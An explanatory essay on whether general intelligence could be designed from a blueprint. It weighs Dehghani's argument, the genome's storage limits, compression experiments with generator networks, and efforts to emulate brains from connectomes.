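# Can general intelligence be engineered from a blueprint?

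## What a blueprint for intelligence would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody prepared it for. This distinguishes it from special-purpose programs such as chess engines. No definition is generally accepted. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare the companies' definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind requires only AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as their standard. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because a developer can achieve skill at almost any known task with enough training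 data. He instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard entirely, arguing that human cognition is not general either. The definition in the opening sentence is close to one that Chollet traces to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, and it does not specify how wide the range of tasks must be.

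Engineers build bridges and engines from drawings that specify every part before anyone makes it. People disagree about whether an AGI could be built that way. In *Design of the Artificial*, Dehghani (2017) claimed that for intelligence "there is no blueprint for the solution", yet he ended the essay by calling evolution's route to intelligence a blueprint to mimic. Both statements can be true only if "blueprint" means something different in each, and the word does have several quite different meanings in ordinary use.

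### Plan, recipe and specification

A raisin loaf can be described in three ways. A *part-level plan* describes every working part of the finished thing and how the parts connect. For the loaf, it would give the position of each raisin, the shape of each bubble in the crumb and the thickness of the crust at every point. Bakers work without such a plan. They use a *recipe*, which describes a process that produces the loaf, such as mixing flour, water, yeast and raisins, kneading the dough, waiting an hour and baking it. A shop that orders the bread may have neither, and may instead send the bakery a *behavioural specification*, which sets requirements for the loaf and leaves the method to the baker. It might require that the loaf weigh 800 grams, slice without crumbling, show a raisin in every slice and stay soft until the third day.

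Mayer (2011), in *Development is epigenetic*, objected to textbooks calling DNA a blueprint. He pointed out that no recipe for raisin cake includes an instruction to place one raisin two centimetres from the corner. A blueprint for the cake would include that instruction. He was following Richard Dawkins, who wrote in 1986 that a recipe is not "in any sense a point-for-point representation" of the cake.

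Having one of these documents does not give you the others. The shop can test a loaf and send it back, but cannot bake one. The baker can make a thousand good loaves without being able to predict where any raisin will land. Someone with only the part-level plan would be worse off than either, because they would know exactly what to make but have no way to put each bubble in its place.

For a house, the part-level plan is the useful document. It shows builders where to put each beam. More important, an engineer can use it to work out whether the floor will hold, and so whether the house will meet the client's specification, before construction starts. A list of parts becomes a design when an engineer can predict from it how the whole will behave. A complete map of the raisins would be little more than a list of parts.

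A blueprint must also be written before the thing it describes is made. Someone could scan a finished loaf and write down where every raisin ended up. The document would contain everything a part-level plan contains, but it would record a loaf that a recipe had already produced. Arguments about blueprints for intelligence easily go wrong by confusing the claim that no part-level description exists with the claim that nobody could have written one beforehand.

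### How people make a neural network

Most AI systems today are neural networks. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary et al., 2026) describes such a network as layers of artificial neurons, each of which holds a number. Connections run from one layer to the next, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A neuron adds up the numbers it receives, adds its own *bias* (a number that acts as a threshold) and applies a simple function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The *architecture* is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the pattern of connections between them.

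Before training begins, people choose the architecture, collect the data (examples, often with the right answers attached) and write the *objective*, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. They also choose a rule that turns the score into corrections. They do not choose the weights, which normally start as random numbers. *Training* is a long series of small corrections to the weights, each in a direction that improves the score.

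A network with two weights is enough to show a correction. Let the input be a number of egg boxes and the wanted output the number of eggs, six to a box. One input neuron feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds one output neuron, and there are no biases. The output is then

output = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × boxes.

Suppose the weights start at *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, and the first example is one box with six eggs. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. If the objective is the squared error, the score is 16, and lower is better.

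To correct the weights, the training program first works out how strongly each one affects the output. Raising *w*₁ by a small amount raises the output by *w*₂ times that amount, so by 1 times. Raising *w*₂ raises it by *w*₁ times the amount, so by 2 times. The program then moves each weight by the shortfall, times that sensitivity, times a small constant known as the learning rate, here 0.1:

*w*₁ becomes 2 + 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 2.4
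*w*₂ becomes 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 1.8

For one box the output is now 2.4 × 1.8 = 4.32, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to about 2.8. A second correction brings the weights to about 2.70 and 2.20 and the output to 5.95. After a few more, the weights settle near 2.71 and 2.21, whose product is six. Engineers call this gradient descent. Training a large model repeats the same kind of step, but with billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples.

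The weights 2.71 and 2.21 follow from the starting values; nobody picked them. If the weights had started at 1 and 2 instead, the same corrections would have ended near 2.21 and 2.71, and the network would count eggs just as well. In a real training run, a random-number generator sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples too. The *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can finish with different weights.

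Anyone who knows that a box holds six eggs can also build the egg counter without training, by setting *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3. So all three kinds of blueprint exist for this toy, including a part-level plan that a person who understands the problem can write in advance.

### What exists for a large network

As a neural network gets larger, the recipe for making it holds up best as a blueprint. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. They describe the architecture, objective and learning rule as formal recipes that people can teach, copy and modify. The line count somewhat understates what is needed, because the recipe also requires the photographs. On their account, most of the information in a trained network comes from the data, which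 reflect a world full of facts that follow from no short rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

Draft specifications for AGI exist. A training objective is a kind of specification, but a narrow one, since it scores outputs on the examples at hand. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to what people want from a general system by adapting psychologists' tests of humans to cover ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, and reading and writing, each worth a tenth of the total mark. In 2025 they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its GPT-5 at 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers can use the tests to find where a system falls short, but not to learn how to build a better one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a list of capabilities is never complete, which is a serious problem if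 the definition of general intelligence includes tasks nobody prepared for. One way around this is to specify a rate of learning instead of a list, which is roughly what Chollet proposes.

How much detail a blueprint needs depends on what its users want to reproduce. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), sorts AGI projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to duplicate. Projects that try to duplicate the brain's structure need something close to a part-by-part plan of a brain. Others try to duplicate behaviour or the capability to solve problems, and they can use any mechanism that meets the specification.

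That leaves the part-level plan of the trained network. The file of weights and the architecture together describe the network completely, but the file doesn't exist until training has produced it. This description is better than the scan of the loaf, because anyone who copies the file gets a second working network, whereas nobody can bake from a scan. Lillicrap and Kording agree that the description is complete, but add that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp from it how the network tells a cat from a dog. Unlike a house drawing, the file doesn't let an engineer work out from the parts what the whole will do without running it.

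Researchers have recovered pieces of that missing understanding. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that had opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail at the task.

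For that one behaviour, a person can read the parts and predict the result. But the researchers found the circuit in an already trained network rather than designing it. OpenAI says that large parts of the computation even in these small models remain uninterpreted. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an unsolved problem.

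### Which blueprint is supposed to be impossible

Chollet quotes a 1958 remark by the computer scientist Friedberg about how to get a machine to practise a profession or translate a language. Either we make a science of the activity so exact that we can tell the machine precisely how to do it, or we build a machine that can manage without being told. The first approach needs a part-level plan, or at least an understanding good enough to write one, while the second needs a recipe.

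The claim that no blueprint for intelligence exists is most interesting when it is about a part-level plan that designers write before the system exists. It cannot sensibly be about recipes, because evolution followed by a childhood has produced human intelligence, and Dehghani himself recommends imitating evolution. Nor is it mainly about specifications, because without a good one people would struggle to recognise an AGI but might still build it.

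Calling such a blueprint "impossible" can mean more than one thing. In the logical sense, it means that the blueprint's existence would involve a contradiction, which is very hard to defend for any system that runs on a computer. If a trained network ever meets the definition of AGI, its weights are a finite list of numbers, and there is no contradiction in someone having typed the same list a day earlier. A critic might reply that intelligence lies partly in how a system interacts with its surroundings, which the list leaves out. The critic would still have to show that even a longer description could not capture what is missing.

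The practical reading is more plausible. On this reading the plan could exist, but nobody could find it without running training, evolution or some other process that produces the system anyway. Lillicrap and Kording support this by considering how far different skills can be compressed. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a short set of rules that plays the board game Go well, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Researchers have not managed to compress networks that sort photographs into categories below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a system that can both play Go and recognise photographs should be harder to compress than one that does either.

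This is suggestive but some way from a proof, and Lillicrap and Kording write only that researchers may want to start looking for proofs. Length alone would not rule out a blueprint. People can design a modern processor with billions of transistors in advance because it consists largely of repeated blocks whose behaviour they understand. So the practical reading also requires that the inner workings of a general intelligence contain too little such repetition for a designer to exploit.

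On the weakest reading, the impossibility applies only to human designers. Lillicrap and Kording allow that some future superhuman AI might understand networks that people never will. Such a machine might also write down the weights of a new network directly, without training it. That would refute the practical reading but not this one, and the lack of a blueprint would then reflect the limits of human minds more than the nature of intelligence.

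The question is whether designers who understood how intelligence works could write a part-by-part plan for an AGI before training or evolution had produced one. If they could not, a second question is whether the obstacle lies in intelligence itself or in the designers.

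## The argument that no blueprint exists

The core of *Design of the Artificial* is a short paragraph. Dehghani begins it by saying that if intelligence is rooted in "contextual, non-local information control and feedback", then no blueprint for the solution exists. The argument has five steps when spelled out.

1. Intelligence depends on context and on non-local feedback. The same part or signal has different effects according to the state of the rest of the system and its surroundings, and information about the whole changes what the parts do.
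2. So there is no fixed correspondence between what the system does with information and the activity of its smallest parts, such as individual neurons.
3. So the mechanisms that produce intelligent behaviour are neither unique nor optimal. Several would do the job, and the one a system happens to have is good enough without being the best.
4. So no blueprint for the solution exists.
5. So trial and error is what remains.

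The order of these steps is a reconstruction. Dehghani goes straight from step 1 to steps 2 and 4, and mentions non-uniqueness and non-optimality a sentence later to explain what he means.

Examples from biology make Step 1 less mysterious. *Beyond Neural Imitation* (Dehghani, 2024), a blog post accompanying a later paper, gives the example of a chemical cue that can make a cell multiply, specialise, move or die, depending on the state of the cell and its tissue. Similarly, a hungry animal and a well-fed one may respond differently to the same sight. Dehghani adds that none of this violates physics, because an organised system only constrains what its parts do. In 2017 he wrote only that "it is possible" that this kind of processing sets biology apart.

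The egg counter from the previous section illustrates step 2. If its first weight is 2, the network counts eggs when the second weight is 3, and shoes when the second weight is 1 and the input is shoe boxes. You can't tell what the network is for from the first weight alone. You also can't work out the weights from knowing that it counts eggs, because any two numbers whose product is six will do. Dehghani claims that you cannot match neurons one by one to what the system does, though he says explicitly that he is not denying that they matter.

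Step 5 is also tentative, since trial and error "stands as the likely candidate". Dehghani's example is the chess master, who tries a few promising lines of play instead of all of them.

### The missing premise

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 unless design requires a unique or optimal target, a premise Dehghani does not state.

An engineer can choose among many adequate solutions as long as she can tell whether her choice will work, so the problem itself doesn't need to determine the design. The premise still has some appeal, because a problem does determine the design if it has exactly one solution, or one that is best by a stated measure. If it has many adequate solutions, it makes little sense to speak of *the* blueprint.

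Bridges are an example. Engineers can span a wide river with an arch, a suspension bridge or a cable-stayed bridge, and they can draw any of these in full detail. The one they build isn't strictly optimal, because they deliberately make it stronger than their calculations require, and a cheaper bridge would probably have stood up too.

The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 do nearly the same job with different control systems. In the Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In most 737s, a control column moves them through cables and hydraulics. Both aircraft have complete drawings. Their autopilots move a control surface on the tail according to the altitude of the whole aircraft. Engineers designed this feedback, which is non-local in the sense of step 1, in advance.

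Compilers are the most difficult case for the missing premise, because people write them even though their task has no unique solution and provably cannot always be done optimally. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang, often produce different instructions from the same program. A perfect compiler would always find the shortest equivalent program, so it would have to turn any program that runs forever and prints nothing into the shortest possible endless loop. Anyone could then find out whether a program that prints nothing ever stops by compiling it and looking at the result. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can settle that question in every case, so a perfect compiler cannot exist.

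If anything, having many solutions helps designers. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* (Galois, 2023), a post on a technology company's blog, points out that early car engineers were probably not preoccupied with horse physiology. They could ignore it because a horse is not the only way to move a carriage. Similarly, Dehghani notes in his own essay that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with strategies quite unlike a human's, and engineers had written much of its chess knowledge by hand.

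General intelligence may not have many solutions. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, suggest that the range of workable solutions may be fairly narrow, so that systems with very different histories end up alike. They call this speculative. (Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to work in bio-inspired AI.) If they are right, step 3 is weaker than it looks, but designers starting from nothing would hardly be better off, since they would have fewer solutions to find. The number of solutions seems the wrong thing to argue about. Dehghani's conclusion needs a different premise, and at least three are available.

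### Only search can find a solution

One version of the argument is that people can find a working mechanism only by trying candidates and keeping what works. This could be true even if many solutions exist, because the difficulty of the search depends on the share of candidates that work. For example, a network with 100 weights that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰ possible settings. If 10²⁴ of them worked, a random guess would still succeed only once in 10⁷⁶ attempts on average.

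Designers use what they understand about a problem to rule out nearly all the candidates without trying them. The repaired premise therefore has to be that nobody will understand intelligence well enough to do this. Dehghani comes close to claiming this when he writes that the time "any intelligent design" needs to find the optimal solution grows steeply as a problem gets larger. But by his own account nobody needs the optimal solution, so he would have to show that designers can't find even an adequate one. The best support for that is still Lillicrap and Kording's evidence that such skills compress poorly, which falls short of a proof.

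Even if the premise is true, it only rules out a plan that comes before the search. *Bio-inspired AI* (Dehghani and Levin, 2024) describes xenobots, small living robots made of frog cells. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to test body plans in simulation, then assembled real cells to match the designs that did well. The search produced a blueprint before anyone built the robots. This example offers less support for blueprints in software, because testing a candidate network means running it, and by then the network already exists.

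### Nobody can list the situations

Another argument is that a designer has to know which situations the system will face, and nobody can know this for a general intelligence. Pezzulo and Levin make this point about organisms, which must cope with conditions that "cannot be fully specified a priori". In one of their examples, experimenters grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail. The eye's nerve connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the animal could use the eye to learn a visual task. No tadpole's ancestors had needed to do this. In his 2024 post, Dehghani extends the point to goals, arguing that trial and error suits problems whose objective is incomplete or changing.

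But designers routinely provide for situations they haven't listed. A pocket calculator correctly adds pairs of numbers that nobody has added before, because its designers built in a rule that covers all of them. An unlistable set of situations makes a lookup table impossible, but it makes a blueprint impossible only if no rule simple enough for people to write covers enough of those situations.

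This premise may also prove too much, because people who train a network can't list the situations either, and they have to choose the training data before they know what the network will meet. Pezzulo and Levin accept something like this consequence. They credit evolution with finding a recipe for intelligence but say it "cannot be static or fixed". If they are right, a recipe written down once and for all faces nearly as strong an objection as a part-level plan.

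### Nobody can check the parts separately

The last option comes from engineering. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, start from the way engineers normally handle a complicated system. Engineers break it down into subsystems and components, write requirements for each component and assign each one to specialists. Then they assemble the components, testing as they go. They assume that if the parts and the connections between them work, the whole system will work.

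According to Cody and colleagues, this assumption depends on being able to separate a component's inputs from its outputs. An AI system often changes its surroundings, which then change what the system receives. Suppose a city tests a route planner on last month's traffic records and finds that it reliably picks the fastest road. Once in use, the planner sends thousands of drivers down that road, which is then no longer the fastest. The test was sound, but it used traffic that the planner had not influenced. The more a system acts on the world, the less engineers can learn from such tests. Cody and colleagues conclude that when inputs and outputs can't be separated, engineers should treat intelligence as a property of the relation between a system and its environment, not of the system alone.

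They propose dividing a system into a core and a periphery instead of components. The *core* is whatever is the same at two different times, and the *periphery* is whatever differs. If a warehouse robot handles boxes and crates on Monday but boxes and sacks on Friday, boxes belong to the core and sacks to the periphery. Ashby's law of requisite variety is, roughly, that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. Engineers can use this law to ask which part of the system is dealing with which changes in the environment, without assuming that the components are independent.

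Cody and colleagues concede that the traditional engineering method of breaking a system down and reassembling it still works for the core. In their account of neural networks, the core contains the functions that pass information between layers and send error corrections back, while the periphery contains the weights and training data. This division is close to the one in the previous section between what people design and what training determines.

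The example doesn't fit their definition very well, though. The definition compares one system at two times, whereas the example relies on what networks in different applications have in common. Many networks also keep the same weights after release. By the definition, those weights would seem to belong to the core, but staying the same doesn't make them any easier for engineers to understand piece by piece.

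The best reply to the main argument is that coupling alone does not make decomposition fail, because control engineers deal with it all the time. An autopilot's outputs change the aircraft's path, which changes the autopilot's inputs, yet engineers still specify the motor that moves the control surface as a separate part. They require the motor to work for every command within a permitted range, so it does not matter that its earlier movements helped produce the current command. They also analyse the aircraft and the surrounding air together, using equations they trust.

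Cody and colleagues could answer that a general intelligence would deal with people, who respond to it in ways that no trusted equation describes. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how poorly we can model the environment, and they don't argue for it. They posit close coupling as the defining feature of engineering general intelligence and leave it to future work to show that their approach has practical value.

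The evidence for this premise is thin, but it bears directly on whether a blueprint is possible, because if true, it means designers cannot predict the whole from its parts. It would also explain why search might be unavoidable. If designers can judge a candidate only by running all of it, they have to run candidates until one works. The best version of Dehghani's argument probably combines these two points. Context and feedback make it impossible to judge the parts separately, so people have to test whole systems, which leaves only trial and error. This version keeps his first and last steps and does not need non-uniqueness or non-optimality.

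### From "no blueprint" to "a time-tested blueprint"

In a 2023 version of the essay, Dehghani replaced the 2017 phrase "no blueprint for the solution" with "no fixed solution". He also softened his verdict on neural networks from "no trace of AGI" to "far from AGI".

The new wording is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the conclusion that no blueprint exists. A solution that isn't fixed changes with circumstances, and engineers can draw complete plans for machines that do this, such as autopilots. So a blueprint might still exist even if the revised claim is true. Even so, both versions keep the closing line about evolution as a blueprint to mimic.

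By 2024 the impossibility claim has disappeared, but Dehghani and Levin keep much of the reasoning behind it. They say that information flow in living things does not correspond one-to-one with microscopic activity, that DNA is not a rigid blueprint, and that organisms facing complex environments cannot rely on optimal solutions worked out beforehand. However, they present all this as principles, such as hierarchical organisation and context-dependent processing, to "guide the design" of intelligent systems. In their conclusion, they call evolution "a time-tested blueprint".

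These positions are consistent, because evolution is a recipe, and someone can recommend a recipe while rejecting plans that specify each part. Dehghani also never opposed design in the broad sense. The abstract of the 2017 essay includes the question of which requirements an AGI's design must meet.

Evolution, however, is a very incomplete recipe. Anyone who wants to imitate it still has to decide what should vary, what to select for and how long to wait, because "trial and error" doesn't specify any of these. The 2024 principles fill some of the gap, but they mostly describe the finished system instead of the process that makes it. They rule out many designs without determining which one to build. Dehghani makes much the same point in the accompanying post, writing that the principles "do not specify a single architecture" but "define a design space".

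Web and preprint searches found no published reply to the 2017 essay or the 2024 paper, but they did not cover every work that cites them. One obvious reply would be that Dehghani's move to a recipe narrows his disagreement with developers of neural networks. They also write a recipe and let a process settle the parts, and he now grants that they are not on the wrong path, though he considers their methods partial. The two sides still disagree about which recipe to use and how much of the finished system to specify in advance.

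## The genome and the wiring diagram as test cases

People often call the genome and the connectome blueprints for an intelligent system. The genome is the complete set of DNA that an animal inherits from its parents, and the connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Dehghani rejected the word for the genome in 2017, calling DNA the "backbone but not blueprint" of what cells compute. Genes switch each other on and off in response to the cell's surroundings, so the same DNA allows many outcomes.

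### Storage space in the genome

The human genome could be a part-by-part plan of the brain only if such a plan fit in it. The genome is a string of about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds. Specifying one of four kinds takes two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte.

Now suppose the plan listed every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. For each synapse, the list would have to name the neuron on the receiving end. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of neurons in an adult human brain at about 86 billion. Naming one of them takes about 36 bits, because you can halve 86 billion about 36 times before only one is left. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, allows at least 1,000 synapses per neuron, or about 10¹⁴ in total.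 The list would then need about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the gap at a million times or more, but his own inputs also give about 600,000.)

These inputs are rough, but no plausible correction closes the gap. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit per synapse. Ten times as many synapses would make the gap ten times as wide, and recording the strength of each one would widen it further. Neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, which take fewer bits to name, but even if every neuron chose its targets from the nearest 10,000, each name would take about 13 bits and the list would still be over 200,000 times too long. The lungfish genome that Zador mentions is more than 40 times the size of ours, and it would still be too small by a factor of about 15,000.

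The count assumes that the connections follow no pattern. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire up a grid of any size. So the count rules out a genome that lists the connections one by one, but not one that contains rules for making them. Zador argues that mammalian genomes contain such rules, which he calls "blueprints", though they are closer to a recipe.

The genome of a small enough animal could hold a complete list of its neural connections. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million. Zador concludes that such a genome could act as a lookup table, and notes that the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons of worms of the same age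 and sex in which as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections differed. So the genome apparently doesn't fix every connection, even in this worm.

### What a short set of rules can build

Rules of this kind can produce specific abilities. Spiders can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. It is less obvious how a few general wiring rules could produce such specific behavior.

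Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network, the generator, to set the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a binary tag, loosely modelled on the molecules that growing nerve cells use to recognise each other. The generator took the tags of two neurons as input and output the weight of the connection between them. Because it had far fewer weights than the large network, it couldn't store each connection separately and had to encode regularities among them.

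The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the generator to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the generator's imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round. They repeated this 500 times for a network that recognised handwritten digits.

That network had about 636,000 adjustable numbers. A generator with 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer, produced a version that classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 98%, and guessing would give 10%. A generator with only 613 numbers still gave 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, performance fell to chance, so the arrangement mattered. On small colour photographs of subjects such as cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76% before training, against 89% for a fully trained network. For the video game BeamRider,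 performance before training was maintained up to about 3,500-fold compression.

The results for learning were weaker. Zador had suggested in 2019 that the genomic bottleneck, his name for the need to specify a large brain with a small genome, might lead to networks that learn rapidly. In the photograph task, the generated networks started from a higher score but improved no faster than ordinary ones. Learning to recognise clothing was slightly harder for networks from a generator trained on digits than for networks that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better, with the generator providing as useful a starting point as a copy of all the original weights.

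These ratios are far below 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible generator grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could in principle allow much more compression. We can't tell from that calculation how well such a network would perform. How much a network can be compressed probably also depends on the task. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to networks that grow by adding modules, and reports that the connections needed for one of its two tasks were harder to compress than those needed for the other.

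Other variants bring the method closer to biology. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one in which the generator gives a range of likely values for each weight and the value is drawn at random from that range, so one genome can yield many slightly different networks, as it does in worms. Animals have to behave while they are still growing, so the generator in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) also takes the stage of development as an input and produces connections suited to that stage.

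Shuvaev and colleagues obtained the generators in these digit, photograph and game experiments by repeatedly training networks and compressing the result, not by writing them by hand. A recipe of 613 numbers fits on a page, but its shortness didn't give anyone a way to write it without that search.

### The same body from different cells

Animal development is more flexible than a rigid wiring rule that works only under normal conditions. Pezzulo and Levin describe newts whose cells carry extra copies of the genome, which makes the cells larger. In an ordinary newt, a cross-section of a kidney tubule shows a ring of eight to ten cells around a central channel. In the altered newts, fewer cells form the same tubule, and the animal as a whole comes out normal. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself to form the channel. This requires different molecular machinery,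 because bending one cell is a different process from coordinating ten.

Development must somehow respond to the shape or size of the tubule and not just count cells, since an instruction to place ten cells in a ring would have failed here. Pezzulo and Levin interpret this as problem-solving, with the cells working towards an anatomical goal. A more modest reading is that some physical signal, such as pressure or curvature, triggers cells to stop growing. The evidence from newts alone isn't enough to decide between these readings, but on either one the instructions don't fix how many cells go where.

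The tadpoles with eyes on their tails, from the previous section, illustrate a similar point about wiring, since no list of connections would include an optic nerve that joins the spinal cord. Pezzulo and Levin stress that the arrangement worked without further mutation and selection, so whatever made it possible was already in ordinary tadpoles. Still, learning a visual task doesn't mean the tadpoles could see normally.

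### What the genome does to the claim

Dehghani is right that a mammal's genome is not a part-level plan of its brain. The genome is too small to hold one, and the newts suggest that development wouldn't work well if it did. But the claim that no blueprint exists can't extend to recipes, because the genome is one. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and produces a generally intelligent person in the great majority of births, even though no two brains have the same wiring.

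The recipe is less complete than the figure of 6 billion bits suggests. It needs a living egg cell to carry it out, then a womb, and then years of experience, which provide much of what an adult knows. Zador gives the example of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups form a map with these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each map has to be learned.

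Biologists have had a nearly complete human genome sequence since 2003, but nobody can work out from it how a brain reasons. Evolution produced the genome through trial and error across vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The genome is therefore good evidence that a compact recipe for intelligence exists, but not that a designer could have written one in advance.

### How to copy a brain

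Engineers could build an intelligent machine by copying a finished brain instead of following the recipe. Non-uniqueness is no obstacle, because they need only one brain that works. The copy would be a part-level plan made from a finished object, like the scan of the raisin loaf, except that a computer could run it.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a *simulation* and an *emulation* when describing what such a copy might be. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but would probably invent an answer if you asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would recall the event or report having no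 memory of it.

Copying a brain involves scanning it, reconstructing its wiring and simulating the result. To scan a brain, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, modellers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, link the neurons according to the map, and run the simulation on a computer. A scan doesn't show how active neurons are, so modellers also want recordings from living animals to set the unknown quantities in the equations and to check the finished model.

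Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far this had got by September 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, with about 5,000 chemical synapses in the 1986 map | Crawling, and zigzag movement guided by chemicals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, with over 50 million synapses | Activity in the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae |
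| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Detailed circuits in parts of the cortex, with connections that are largely inferred |

The fly model in the table is the best evidence that we can learn a lot from wiring alone. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built it from more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, loses some of the total over time and fires when it passes a threshold. The researchers took general values from earlier fly studies and adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly a synapse affects the next neuron. They chose it so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron involved in feeding to about 80% of its maximum. The model was right on 91% of 164 experimental predictions, including the effects of silencing particular neurons.

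That is impressive for a model with a single adjusted number. It is also a fairly gentle test, since the predictions concern two well-studied circuits and the researchers had tuned the number on one of them. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, which is not true of a real fly, and the model has no body. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 report, which calls the results encouraging.)

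### Why the worm is still unfinished

The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans has not yet been enough to copy the animal in full. John White and colleagues published the diagram in 1986, after a 15-year project that combined sections from five worms. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011, and its model can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm (2024) puts a simulated nervous system in a simulated body and feeds what the body senses back to the neurons. It moves towards chemicals in a realistic zigzag, but includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Neither model comes close to the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning, sleep and searching for food.

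A wiring diagram omits much of what determines how a circuit behaves. An electron microscope shows that two neurons touch, but reveals little about which chemicals pass between them or which receptors detect those chemicals. It often misses gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. It also shows only a single moment, so it can't record how connections strengthen or weaken with experience.

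In the worm, many signals don't follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on other cells without crossing a synapse. The worm has more than 300 small proteins, called neuropeptides, that can carry signals this way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet accounts for them.

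The worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, and many of its neurons respond by degrees instead of firing in distinct pulses. This may be why the fly looks easier to model in some respects, even though it has several hundred times as many neurons. The fly may also look easier because of the tests used, since predicting which neurons respond to sugar is easier than reproducing everything an animal does.

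When measurements are missing, modellers fill the gaps by fitting. BAAIWorm's designers adjusted the properties of its synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. For a model of the fly's visual system, researchers took the connections from a scan and trained the remaining quantities on film clips until the network could detect motion. In practice, copying a brain involves both following a plan and training. Recordings alone often can't identify one correct setting, since several may fit them equally well.

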